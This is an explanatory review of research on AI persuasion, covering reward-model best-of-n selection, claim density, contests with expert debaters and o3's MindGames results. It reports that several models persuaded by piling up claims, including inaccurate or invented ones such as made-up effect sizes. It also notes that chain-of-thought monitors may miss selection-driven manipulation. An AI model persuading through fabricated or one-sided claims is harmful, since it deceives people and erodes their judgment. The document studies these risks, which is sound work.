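# Persuasive AI systems with little causal understanding: the risks, and whether restrictions and monitoring address them

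## What does it mean for an AI system to persuade well but understand causes poorly?

AI persuasion is the influence that AI systems, especially chatbots, have on what people believe and do. Most research on it measures how far opinions move after a conversation and which systems move them furthest. A separate question is how much a system has to understand to have that effect. A chatbot might pick persuasive replies very reliably but have little internal representation of why they work, whether the reason lies in the facts under discussion or in the reader's mind.

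A small chatbot that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* comes close to this description. It is based on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, which is a neural network that has learned to predict text from an enormous number of examples. The model has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), about a fiftieth as many as the largest Llama model in the study. A network that only predicts text is poor at conversation, so developers then shape its behaviour through post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main methods are further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not.

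Hackenburg and colleagues gave the small model ordinary chat training, then paired it with a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's large models, tuned on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a listener's opinion would shift. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies, and the listener saw only the one the reward model scored highest, a procedure called best-of-n selection. Participants, all adults in the UK, rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved by about 6 points without the reward model and about 9 points with it. With the reward model, the small model was at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024.

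Nothing in this procedure requires the chatbot to represent why a reply works. Its network was the same with and without the scorer, so it understood housing policy and voters no better when its effect was 9 points than when it was 6. The scorer's understanding is harder to judge, because it was a large model that contained a lot of information about people and may have used some of it. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not ask the chatbot to explain its success, or test the pair on an audience unlike the British adults whose reactions had trained the scorer. A chatbot that reliably moves opinion, cannot explain how, and does badly with unfamiliar listeners is therefore partly hypothetical, since they measured only the first of those traits. Effects in a paid survey may not carry over to ordinary life either. *How do AI models persuade*, by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in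 the study, points out that people outside an experiment may not choose to sit through long political conversations full of facts.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Research on AI mostly uses "persuasion" to mean any communication that changes what a person believes or does, by fair or unfair means, though some writers keep the word for honest argument. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give a practical reason for the wider sense: a person or model instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix fair and unfair methods, and experimenters need a word for the mixture. Even in this wider sense, persuasion differs from coercion by threats because the listener could in principle resist it.

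*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) is the usual source for the distinction between two kinds of persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs, but plenty of manipulation involves no falsehood, as when someone plays on a friend's guilt to get a favour.

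Rational persuasion and manipulation are harder to tell apart in conversation than in theory. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Jones and Bergen raise a case that matters more for chatbots, the selective use of facts. A reply that gives six true statistics, all supporting the same side, appeals to the listener's reason but also makes it harder for them to reason well.

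The definitions also differ on whether manipulation must be deliberate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same framework, but describes manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing a person's capacity to reason. The earlier definition depends on a message's likely effect on the listener, whatever produced it. The two could therefore classify the same message differently if it came from a system that plans nothing, and whether manipulation requires intent is itself disputed. The effect-based definition is easier to apply to a chatbot, since philosophers do not agree on whether language models have intentions.

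Deception raises the same difficulty, so Jones and Bergen distinguish two kinds. They call deception strategic when it depends on rewards or instructions, so that the system would produce true statements if those were rewarded more. A chatbot that makes up a statistic because its predictions don't match the facts also leaves someone with a false belief, but without any incentive to mislead. They use "deception" for both, partly because researchers often cannot tell them apart from the outside.

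Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. They argue that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it does not respect the person's own deliberation. Whether it also leaves the person worse off depends on whether it succeeds and on what it persuades them to believe or do. Fair persuasion can also cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who accepts good reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Honest arguments from a source that understands the subject poorly carry that kind of risk.

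### What a causal model adds

A causal model represents how the parts of something produce its behaviour, so that people can work out what a new intervention would do. It is also called a "gears-level model", a term from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. *Gears in understanding* (Valentine, 2017) introduced the image there, after Valentine had used it at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on thinking.

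One of Valentine's examples is a pupil adding 25 and 18. The pupil writes a small 1 above the 2, because the teacher said to, and gets 43. Another pupil writes the same 1 but knows that it stands for ten. Both would get the same marks on a page of similar sums, but Valentine's three tests for gears distinguish them. One test is whether you could imagine the rule being different while everything else stayed the same, which the obedient pupil easily could. Another is whether you could work the rule out again if you forgot it, which only the pupil who knows what the 1 stands for could do. The third is how much you would learn if the model turned out to be wrong. The obedient pupil would learn little except that the method had failed. That pupil would also probably get stuck adding 1 hour 45 minutes to 2 hours 30 minutes, where the carrying happens at sixty. Valentine treats gears as a matter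 of degree, with most of what anyone knows about other people somewhere in the middle.

*Gears vs Behavior* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a sealed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Given hundreds of thousands of measurements, a statistical model could predict the wheel's motion from the crank's almost perfectly and still contain no information about what is inside the box. The example helps distinguish three tasks that are all called "understanding". Prediction is forecasting the wheel's motion from the crank's while the box stays as it has always been. Reasoning about an intervention is working out what will happen if someone throws a switch on the lid that nobody has touched before. Reasoning about what would have happened concerns a single past event, such as whether a wheel that stopped at noon would have kept turning had the switch stayed where it was. The statistical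 model predicts very well, but the data it learned from give it no basis for the other two tasks.

Wentworth gives a real example from economics. In nearly a century of data, unemployment fell when inflation rose. When central banks changed their policies to pursue more inflation, people came to expect it and changed their behaviour, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were high together. Economists who had modelled the expectations of individual people had predicted that the pattern would break down. Listeners can likewise notice a sales technique and stop responding to it.

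Persuasion complicates the scheme a little, because every reply is already an intervention on somebody. With enough feedback, a persuader can learn what effects its actions have without learning why. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019), Wentworth describes two ways a company that refinances car loans could improve its advertising. It can try hundreds of versions of an advert and keep whatever gets clicks, or it can study who takes out such loans and what happens to them afterwards. Trial and error is cheaper and brings results sooner. But if the company moves its adverts to a new channel, different people see them and it has to start testing again, whereas its knowledge of borrowers probably still holds.

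The company that only tests adverts is causally shallow because it can predict which actions work in familiar conditions without representing why they work. A chatbot is also causally shallow if its scorer has learned only which replies tend to precede a change of mind. A *shallow persuader* is a system that persuades well although its persuasion draws on little or no causal modelling or planning. Good results can come with little causal understanding. Wentworth also recounts an experiment in which groups of people shifted weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp faster. They often found the best settings, but they barely improved at predicting how untried settings would perform.

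### The subject, the listener and the plan

A persuasive AI system can lack causal understanding of more than one thing, most obviously the subject under discussion. A chatbot arguing for rent control may reproduce the standard case for it, and the standard answers to objections, with no representation of what rents depend on. That would probably be enough for most conversations, but the chatbot would do worse if asked how the policy would affect a town where half the homes are empty.

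The system may instead lack a causal model of the listener. Psychologists call the ability to understand other people in terms of their beliefs and wishes "theory of mind". *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes versions of this ability that earlier tests tend to blur. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, somebody moves it while she is away, and a child is asked where she will look for it. The child can answer correctly from the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to Sally. Moore and colleagues call this mapping from cues to behaviour *associative*. A *causal* theory of mind represents beliefs and wishes as causes of behaviour. *Planning theory of mind* means using such a model in a live exchange to work out how to change those beliefs and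 wishes. Someone who wants to talk a friend into a vegan diet might first find out whether the friend cares about animals, worries about the climate or loves to cook, and choose the argument accordingly. A persuader without that ability can still recite the most popular argument for veganism, which will suit many friends well.

Planning over many steps is another separate ability. The persuader says something now because of what it will make possible ten messages later. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a training problem in its own right. A reward given only at the end of a conversation carries almost no information about which messages helped, so the method estimates a simulated listener's state of mind at every turn and rewards the persuading model based on that estimate. The British chatbot chose one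 reply at a time and never compared whole sequences of replies, although a scorer trained on how conversations turned out could still favour a remark that helps later.

Evidence about one of these abilities is not evidence about the others. A doctor can know exactly how a vaccine works and have no idea why a frightened patient refuses it. A good car salesman may read customers well but know little about engines and never plan beyond his next sentence. AI systems are at least as uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their capabilities "jagged" because the same system can excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, persuaded people without showing any planning theory of mind. That finding concerns o3's model of the listener and doesn't show how well it understood the policies it was arguing about.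 Conversely, the leading models of late 2026, which make new discoveries in mathematics and science, clearly have causal understanding of some subjects, but a particular persuasive message from one of them may use none of it.

### Why the separation matters for safety

Many safeguards make most sense if a dangerous manipulator has to plan or reason deeply. Some try to keep a model from developing the abilities it would need. For example, a developer can reward each step of the model's work separately, so that training doesn't reward planning ahead, or can leave material about human psychology out of the training data. Other safeguards try to detect the reasoning as it happens. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor is a person or program that inspects a system's reasoning, outputs or internal state for signs of harmful behaviour,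 and it might find a plan to manipulate someone in the chain of thought.

It is unclear what either approach would do about the small British chatbot. Its extra 3 points came from a separate reward model that scored each candidate reply. If the chatbot had written out its reasoning first, monitoring that text would have revealed the instruction to persuade, which is useful to know, but not why the listener received this reply instead of one of the other eleven. Removing the chatbot's ability to plan far ahead would not have changed the selection step. Monitoring the replies themselves, or asking what the reward model was for, would have revealed more.

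Shallow persuaders have weaknesses that count in favour of the safeguards. The scorer needed tens of thousands of conversations with people much like its eventual targets, and if Wentworth's argument is right, it would lose accuracy as the audience changed. If such systems only work where somebody can keep supplying fresh feedback, safeguards built for deep planners may miss little. But a company with millions of daily users has plenty of feedback, and testing replies again on a new audience may cost it less than finding out why the old ones worked.

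## What makes AI systems persuasive?

The small British chatbot came out of a much larger project. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments to find out what matters most in a chatbot's ability to change opinions: its size, its training, its information about the listener, or its instructions on how to argue. They tested 19 language models on 707 political statements with 42,357 people. The published total of 76,977 participants is higher because it counts people once for each experiment they joined. The average conversation lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes.

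### Size, personal data and instructions

Larger models, as measured by the computation used in their initial training, persuaded people more. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 points on the 100-point agreement scale. The trend was clear among models that the researchers had given identical chat training. Among commercial models, whose developers use different and mostly undisclosed post-training methods, the trend was too uncertain to distinguish from no trend. Those differences in post-training may explain why. Two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, but the version from March 2025 beat the one from August 2024 by 3.5 points, slightly more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI's later post-training had apparently made the model much more persuasive, though outsiders cannot see what changed.

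Personal information made little difference, despite public worry about "microtargeting". In the simplest version, a model received the listener's initial rating and written explanation of it. More elaborate versions also used details such as age, education and party in training the chatbot or its reward model. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average across all the methods, and no method added more than a point.

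The instructions given to the models mattered more. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, while those told to lead with facts, evidence and research findings moved them by 10.60. Two of the instructions based on psychological theories of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive: deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's views at length before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's own values. These two strategies depend most obviously on understanding the listener. Their poor results could mean that such understanding is overrated, or that the models of early 2025 were bad at using it.

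The researchers then used GPT-4o to measure claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion among all the experimental conditions, and for 75% among the commercial models.

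Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The automatic fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions called for facts. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, training and instructions, people's views shifted by 15.9 points and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

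The false claims were probably a by-product of the push for more claims. After the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others. Telling one large model to make information up also didn't make it more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

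### How best-of-n selection works

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to persuade. First, they trained models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Second, they trained a reward model to select each reply from 12 candidates (20 in the final experiment). This method, called best-of-n selection, added 2.32 points on average to the small and the large Llama models, and it was the one used for the small British chatbot. To train the reward model, the researchers cut each earlier conversation off after every turn, so a seven-turn conversation supplied seven training examples. From each example, the model learned to predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

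A simple calculation shows why this can work even if the reward model is a poor judge. Suppose the possible replies to a message differ in how far they would move the listener, and that these effects follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, a measure of spread. The best of 12 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge choosing among 12 replies would gain, on average, about 1.63σ more than a random pick.

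A real judge makes mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between its scores and the true effects, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be guessing. A reply that scores one standard deviation above average is then only ρ standard deviations better than average in reality, so the expected gain shrinks in proportion:

gain per reply ≈ 1.63 × ρ × σ

If the spread is 1 point and the correlation is 0.3, both invented for this example, the gain is about 0.49 points per reply. If the gains added up over seven replies, the total would be 3.4 points, a little more than the 3 points the small Llama model actually gained. Gains in a real conversation probably overlap, so this total is not a reliable way to estimate the true correlation. But it shows that a weak predictor can have a substantial effect if the system uses it at every turn. Extra candidates help less and less. The best of 20 is 1.87 standard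 deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is only about 2.5 above it.

The formula also helps explain why the same method added only 0.63 points on average on commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. In the formula, halving σ halves the gain. They also think their procedure understates what selection could do, because all the candidates in a conversation followed the same instruction, so the reward model could pick the best of 12 stories but couldn't choose a statistic instead.

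With the reward model, the small Llama was more persuasive than the plain version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which shifted people's views by 7.6 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the small model's own ability, because the reward model was built from the much larger GPT-4o.

The system does this without simulating how the listener would answer each candidate. If earlier conversations that opened with a question tended to end in larger shifts, the reward model would score opening questions highly, regardless of how the current listener would respond.

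The researchers also trained the reward model to predict the listener's next message and how the listener would rate the conversation, to stop it from fitting quirks of the data. The selection step didn't use these predictions, but learning to make them may have taught the model something about how people respond.

### Contests with expert persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled early experiments comparing AI and human persuaders and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. Results varied widely between settings. The models have improved since most of those experiments, and few of the human persuaders were experts.

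*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of people across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on political opinions, the models were told to use many facts, the instruction that had worked best in 2025. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved listeners by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

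The team then tried to close the gap from both sides. On the human side, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

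The researchers also limited the AI to messages of about the debaters' length and delayed them to match the debaters' speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

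Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of claims explains most of the AI's advantage over human persuaders. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Human groups that made more claims also persuaded more. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. Accurate claims alone accounted for 75% of the variation, which suggests that inaccurate claims contributed too. This difference is weak evidence because there were only 13 data points, but accurate and inaccurate claims also had similar associations with persuasion in more detailed analyses.

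Most of the effect had worn off when the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect is still notable for a single chat, because few political messages have a measurable effect for that long. The follow-up did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, and people who use chatbots every day might have many of them.

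The experiment favoured the AI in some respects. Participants were paid volunteers who agreed to a text conversation with a stranger, typically lasting 14 minutes. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared material, or type while waiting for an answer. Canvassers may also rely on their voice, their facial expressions and meeting people at their door, none of which the experiment allowed. The results are evidence about typed conversations between strangers, and much weaker evidence about persuasion by a trusted friend or a doctor.

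### Does the number of claims do the work?

A good deal of the evidence suggests that AI systems persuade through sheer volume, without insight into the listener. Personal data added little, listening-based strategies did badly, and the AI lost its lead when it had to write like a human. Among the human persuaders, those who said they relied on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who said they relied on facts.

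But the experiment with the slowed-down AI changed several things at once. A 55-word message has room for fewer claims, and also less room to answer an objection, explain a mechanism or acknowledge what the listener just said. Listeners rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower for feeling understood. The delay itself may also have mattered, since it gave people time to think of counterarguments. So the experiment shows that the AI's advantage depends on writing a lot quickly, but it can't separate the effect of the claims from the effects of everything else in a long, fast message.

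The 2025 project is a better test because the team randomly assigned instructions to conversations and counted the claims made under each instruction. The figures below come from its third experiment, which used only commercial models.

| Instruction to the model | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with the plain instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
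| Argue like a professional debater | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Mix any of the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Plain ("be as persuasive as you can") | 4.3 | 0 |
| Draw out the listener's views first | 2.4 | −3.5 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |

The instruction that produced the most claims was the most persuasive and the two that produced the fewest were the least persuasive, as the claims account predicts. The instructions in the middle of the table fit that account badly. Models instructed to show that other people agree made almost three times as many claims as models given the plain instruction, but were slightly less persuasive. Models free to mix strategies made about the same number and were almost 3 points more persuasive. A likely reason is that the count treats all claims alike. A statistic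 about how many neighbours support a policy is just as checkable as one about what the policy would achieve, but it gives the listener less reason to support the policy.

On the Llama models, the reward model raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have added about 0.35 points, but the gain was 2.32. Even the steepest slope that Hackenburg and colleagues report for this experiment, 0.49 points per claim, would explain only about a quarter of the gain. These slopes come from comparing conditions and may not apply to single replies, so the calculation is rough. Still, most of the improvement seems to have come from which replies the reward model selected, with only a little due to the number of claims in them.

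The data from the expert contest fit several explanations of why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a small amount of evidence. A long list might contain the one argument that this particular listener cares about. Or listeners might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the items. If a list works because something on it will suit almost anyone, then a system can make up for not knowing the listener by making more claims. A human canvasser with 50 words has to guess what matters to the person, while a chatbot with 300 words can cover housing costs, crime, schools and fairness in one message and leave the listener to pick out what matters.

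These results don't rule out that AI systems persuade partly by adapting to their listeners. The personalisation tests measured whether information supplied in advance helps, and even the chatbots without it could adjust to what people wrote. People who only read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o moved by 6.1 points, while those who had a conversation with the same model moved by about 3 points more. The difference could come from responsiveness or from volume, since a conversation also contains more text. Separating the two would take an experiment that holds the claims fixed and varies only whether they address what the listener has said.

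On balance, volume explains a large part of the difference between AI and human persuaders, and the choice of content explains much of the rest. Choosing good content doesn't require deep insight, since the reward model did this by scoring replies. Future systems will probably also produce a high volume. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the 2025 persuasion prompt with a newer model and found 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier project. The newer model is the obvious explanation, but the two studies were not a controlled comparison.

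A persuader that works by supplying information may also do some good. Most of the claims in the 2025 project were accurate, and in the expert contest some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. Someone who changes their mind after reading thirty mostly true facts may have learned something, even if the facts all support one side. But listeners could not tell when the facts were wrong. In the expert contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

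### From opinions to actions

The link between claims and persuasion seems to hold only for opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight strategies compared, giving information about the issue changed attitudes the most but produced the fewest signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others produced the most, raising the share by 23.7 points.

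Across the eight strategies, success at changing attitudes did not predict success at getting signatures. Eight is too few to rule out a moderate link, but the first experiment, with 15 conditions, found none either. Hackenburg and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Someone who already supports nuclear disarmament needs few further facts about it, so a specific request, or help in deciding when to sign, may be more useful.

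AI was also much better than humans at raising charitable donations. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so information may have played a part, though these facts differ from general facts about an issue. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the team asked about, including emotion, commitment and information. This may only mean that they had found the AI convincing overall, so the ratings don't settle whether information played a part. When the team offered participants a new bonus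 about four and a half months later, it could no longer detect any effect on what they gave.

Signing a petition and giving away a share of £1 are small commitments, so the same methods might not change how people vote or whether they vaccinate their children. The petition experiments also suggest that technique matters less for actions than for opinions, since all eight strategies worked and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to using AI this way may be getting people to have the conversation, which is easy in a paid survey.

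## Can a system persuade people without a causal model of their minds?

A persuader can succeed in an open conversation about politics in many ways, so success there shows little about whether the persuader has modelled the listener. Moore and colleagues test for that modelling directly with a game called MindGames. They used it to test whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has planning theory of mind or only associative theory of mind, which links cues to likely behaviour. They then had o3 persuade real people to see whether the difference mattered.

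### How the game works

A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as three policies on language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect the safety of the models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five of the effects. It likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three outcomes, and chooses the proposal that looks best given what it knows.

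The researchers set up every game so that the target starts out preferring a proposal the persuader doesn't want, so the persuader loses if it says nothing. It also loses if it reveals everything, because the target then switches to another proposal the persuader doesn't want. The target chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts and stays ignorant of the others.

In Moore and colleagues' example, the persuader wants proposal A, while the target, who likes safety, speed and trust, initially prefers C. The target doesn't know that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety, or that B increases both speed and trust. If each effect the target likes adds a point, each one the target dislikes removes a point, and A starts at zero, then the scores have to be as follows.

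| What the persuader discloses | A | B | C | Target chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (a tie goes to the earlier favourite) |
| A speeds up development, and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Both of those facts, and B increases speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The right facts depend on the target. If this one had disliked fast development, the first fact would have counted against A.

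In the REVEALED condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and one well-chosen message can win. In the HIDDEN condition, the persuader has to realise that it needs this information and get it by asking. An associative persuader should do well in REVEALED, where it can match the target's stated likes to the facts available, and badly in HIDDEN. A persuader with planning theory of mind should do well in both.

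Luck helps very little. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are ruinous and five make no difference. If a persuader discloses *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never disclosing a ruinous fact. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts come up, given that no ruinous one does. The product is highest, at about 7.5%, with six facts.

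### Against a rational bot

In Experiment 1 the target was a simple program. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, accepted every disclosed fact and ignored everything else, including flattery and emotional appeals. GPT-4o sorted the persuader's messages into disclosures and questions, and a fixed rule determined the bot's choice. The human results came from 124 people who had played for an earlier study by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*

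o3 won 65% of its games when it could see the bot's knowledge and preferences, compared with 22% for human players. Without that information, o3 won 6%, no better than chance, while humans won 29%.

The players' messages help to explain the reversal. In HIDDEN, people asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and disclosed 2.5 facts, while the model asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. In one game that o3 lost, it opened with a sales pitch for proposal A that disclosed four facts and assumed the bot wanted fast progress and public trust. o3 didn't ask whether the bot liked those things until its fourth message, and the bot disliked both. o3 then made up sizes for the effects, including a "10-point swing" in safety, although the game has no such sizes and the bot ignored them. One successful human player began by asking the bot what it was choosing and what it liked and disliked.

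The earlier study had found the same pattern with o1-preview, an older OpenAI reasoning model that won 78% of its games in REVEALED but did 11 percentage points worse than people in HIDDEN. People also made better use of the conversation. In HIDDEN, none of them had won after one message, but 20% had won by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models did about equally well whether they sent one message or eight.

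The human score of 29% is low for an ability that people supposedly use all the time. Individual results varied widely, with some players winning every game and others none. Players had to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many struggled with the instructions.

### Against people

Experiment 2 replaced the bot with human targets, who played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In Experiment 3, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey beforehand, so persuaders could change what a target cared about as well as what the target knew.

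| Target | Condition | o3's success | Human persuaders' success | Games (o3 / human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | HIDDEN | 6% | 29% | about 200 each |
| Rational bot | REVEALED | 65% | 22% | about 200 each |
| Person playing a role | HIDDEN | 51% | 34% | 43 / 44 |
| Person playing a role | REVEALED | 66% | 35% | 35 / 62 |
| Person with their own views | HIDDEN | 43% | 37% | 23 / 57 |
| Person with their own views | REVEALED | 94% | 54% | 18 / 48 |

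When persuading people, o3 was no longer at a disadvantage in HIDDEN. Its leads there were small enough to be due to chance, while its leads in REVEALED were larger and statistically significant. In HIDDEN, it asked only about one question every two games but still disclosed about twice as many facts as the human persuaders.

One reason is that people volunteer information. When a target in Experiment 3 mentioned that the health of the oceans mattered most to them, o3 immediately presented the energy project it was promoting as a benefit to reefs. When targets reveal what they value, the persuader doesn't have to ask, which makes the HIDDEN condition more like REVEALED, where o3 performed well.

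But the information people volunteered can't explain most of o3's success. Moore and colleagues also calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after hearing the facts each human target heard. In Experiment 2's HIDDEN condition, the facts o3 disclosed would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games, but o3 persuaded the person in 51%. If o3 had used people's remarks to pick the two winning facts, those facts would have worked on the bot too.

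The same is true of the human persuaders. They won 34% of these games, but their disclosures would also have persuaded the bot in only 2%. People can play the game by careful questioning when nothing else works, but they rarely did when the listener was another person. In HIDDEN, they asked 6.1 questions per game in Experiment 1, but only 1.6 in Experiment 2 and 1.3 in Experiment 3.

It is less clear what worked instead. Some of o3's arguments relied on apparently invented details. The game specifies only whether a proposal raises or lowers things like energy production, but o3 told one target about turbines that turn at less than five revolutions per minute and a 2% royalty for the local town. In another game, it argued that a wider choice of school meals would lead children to throw away up to a fifth of their food. Moore and colleagues suggest that the volume of information may itself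 persuade people, which would fit the evidence on claim density, but their data give this little support. After they adjusted for the type of persuader and the condition, persuasion was no more successful in games where more facts were disclosed, and in Experiment 2 longer messages were associated with less success. They counted only the nine official facts, though, so their analysis would miss the effect of invented ones.

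The bot was also harder to persuade than a reasonable person would be, because it kept its earlier favourite when two proposals were tied. A person could accept the persuader's choice in a tie without losing anything. The human targets in Experiment 2 were easier to persuade, but they were no worse off for it. By the values assigned to them, their choices were as good as the bot's in 81% of games and better in the other 19%. Some games contained an outcome that suited both sides better than the target's first choice, and people often found it. The experiment therefore shows persuasion with little modelling of the listener, but it doesn't show people being persuaded to make choices that were bad for them.

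### Does o3 really lack a model of the listener?

The results with human targets come from small samples. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice did not fit the assigned or estimated values, since such a target might not have understood the task. This removed 182 of 413 games in Experiment 2 and 224 of 422 in Experiment 3, in addition to the games that players did not finish. The 94% in the table comes from the 18 games left after 65 were excluded. With the excluded games put back, the researchers could no longer be confident that seeing the target's mind helped o3 in Experiment 3. But o3 still led human persuaders in REVEALED, and in Experiment 3 its lead became significant in HIDDEN as well. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the finding that o3 persuades people at least as well as ordinary human persuaders is fairly secure.

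The 6% against the bot comes from a much larger sample but is hard to interpret. To win in HIDDEN, a persuader has to realise that the target may know and want different things, ask about them, remember the answers and then choose which facts to disclose. A failure at any step produces a low score. In REVEALED, o3 could usually do the last step, which requires working out what a particular listener will choose after hearing some facts and not others. That is a simple kind of reasoning about interventions on a mind. Moore and colleagues accept that success in REVEALED takes a limited form of planning theory of mind, so their paper's title, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, somewhat overstates their results.

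In the 2025 study, Moore and colleagues tried several changes to the HIDDEN condition, with 20 games for each, and the results help show which step fails. Telling o1-preview that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not help. Including an example of a well-played game in the prompt raised its success from 20% to 60%. When they made it choose on every turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, it won 80% of the time, about as often as in REVEALED. It seems that o1-preview could use the answers well but rarely asked for them. Models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, asked more questions under these changes but won no more games, so they probably also had trouble using the answers.

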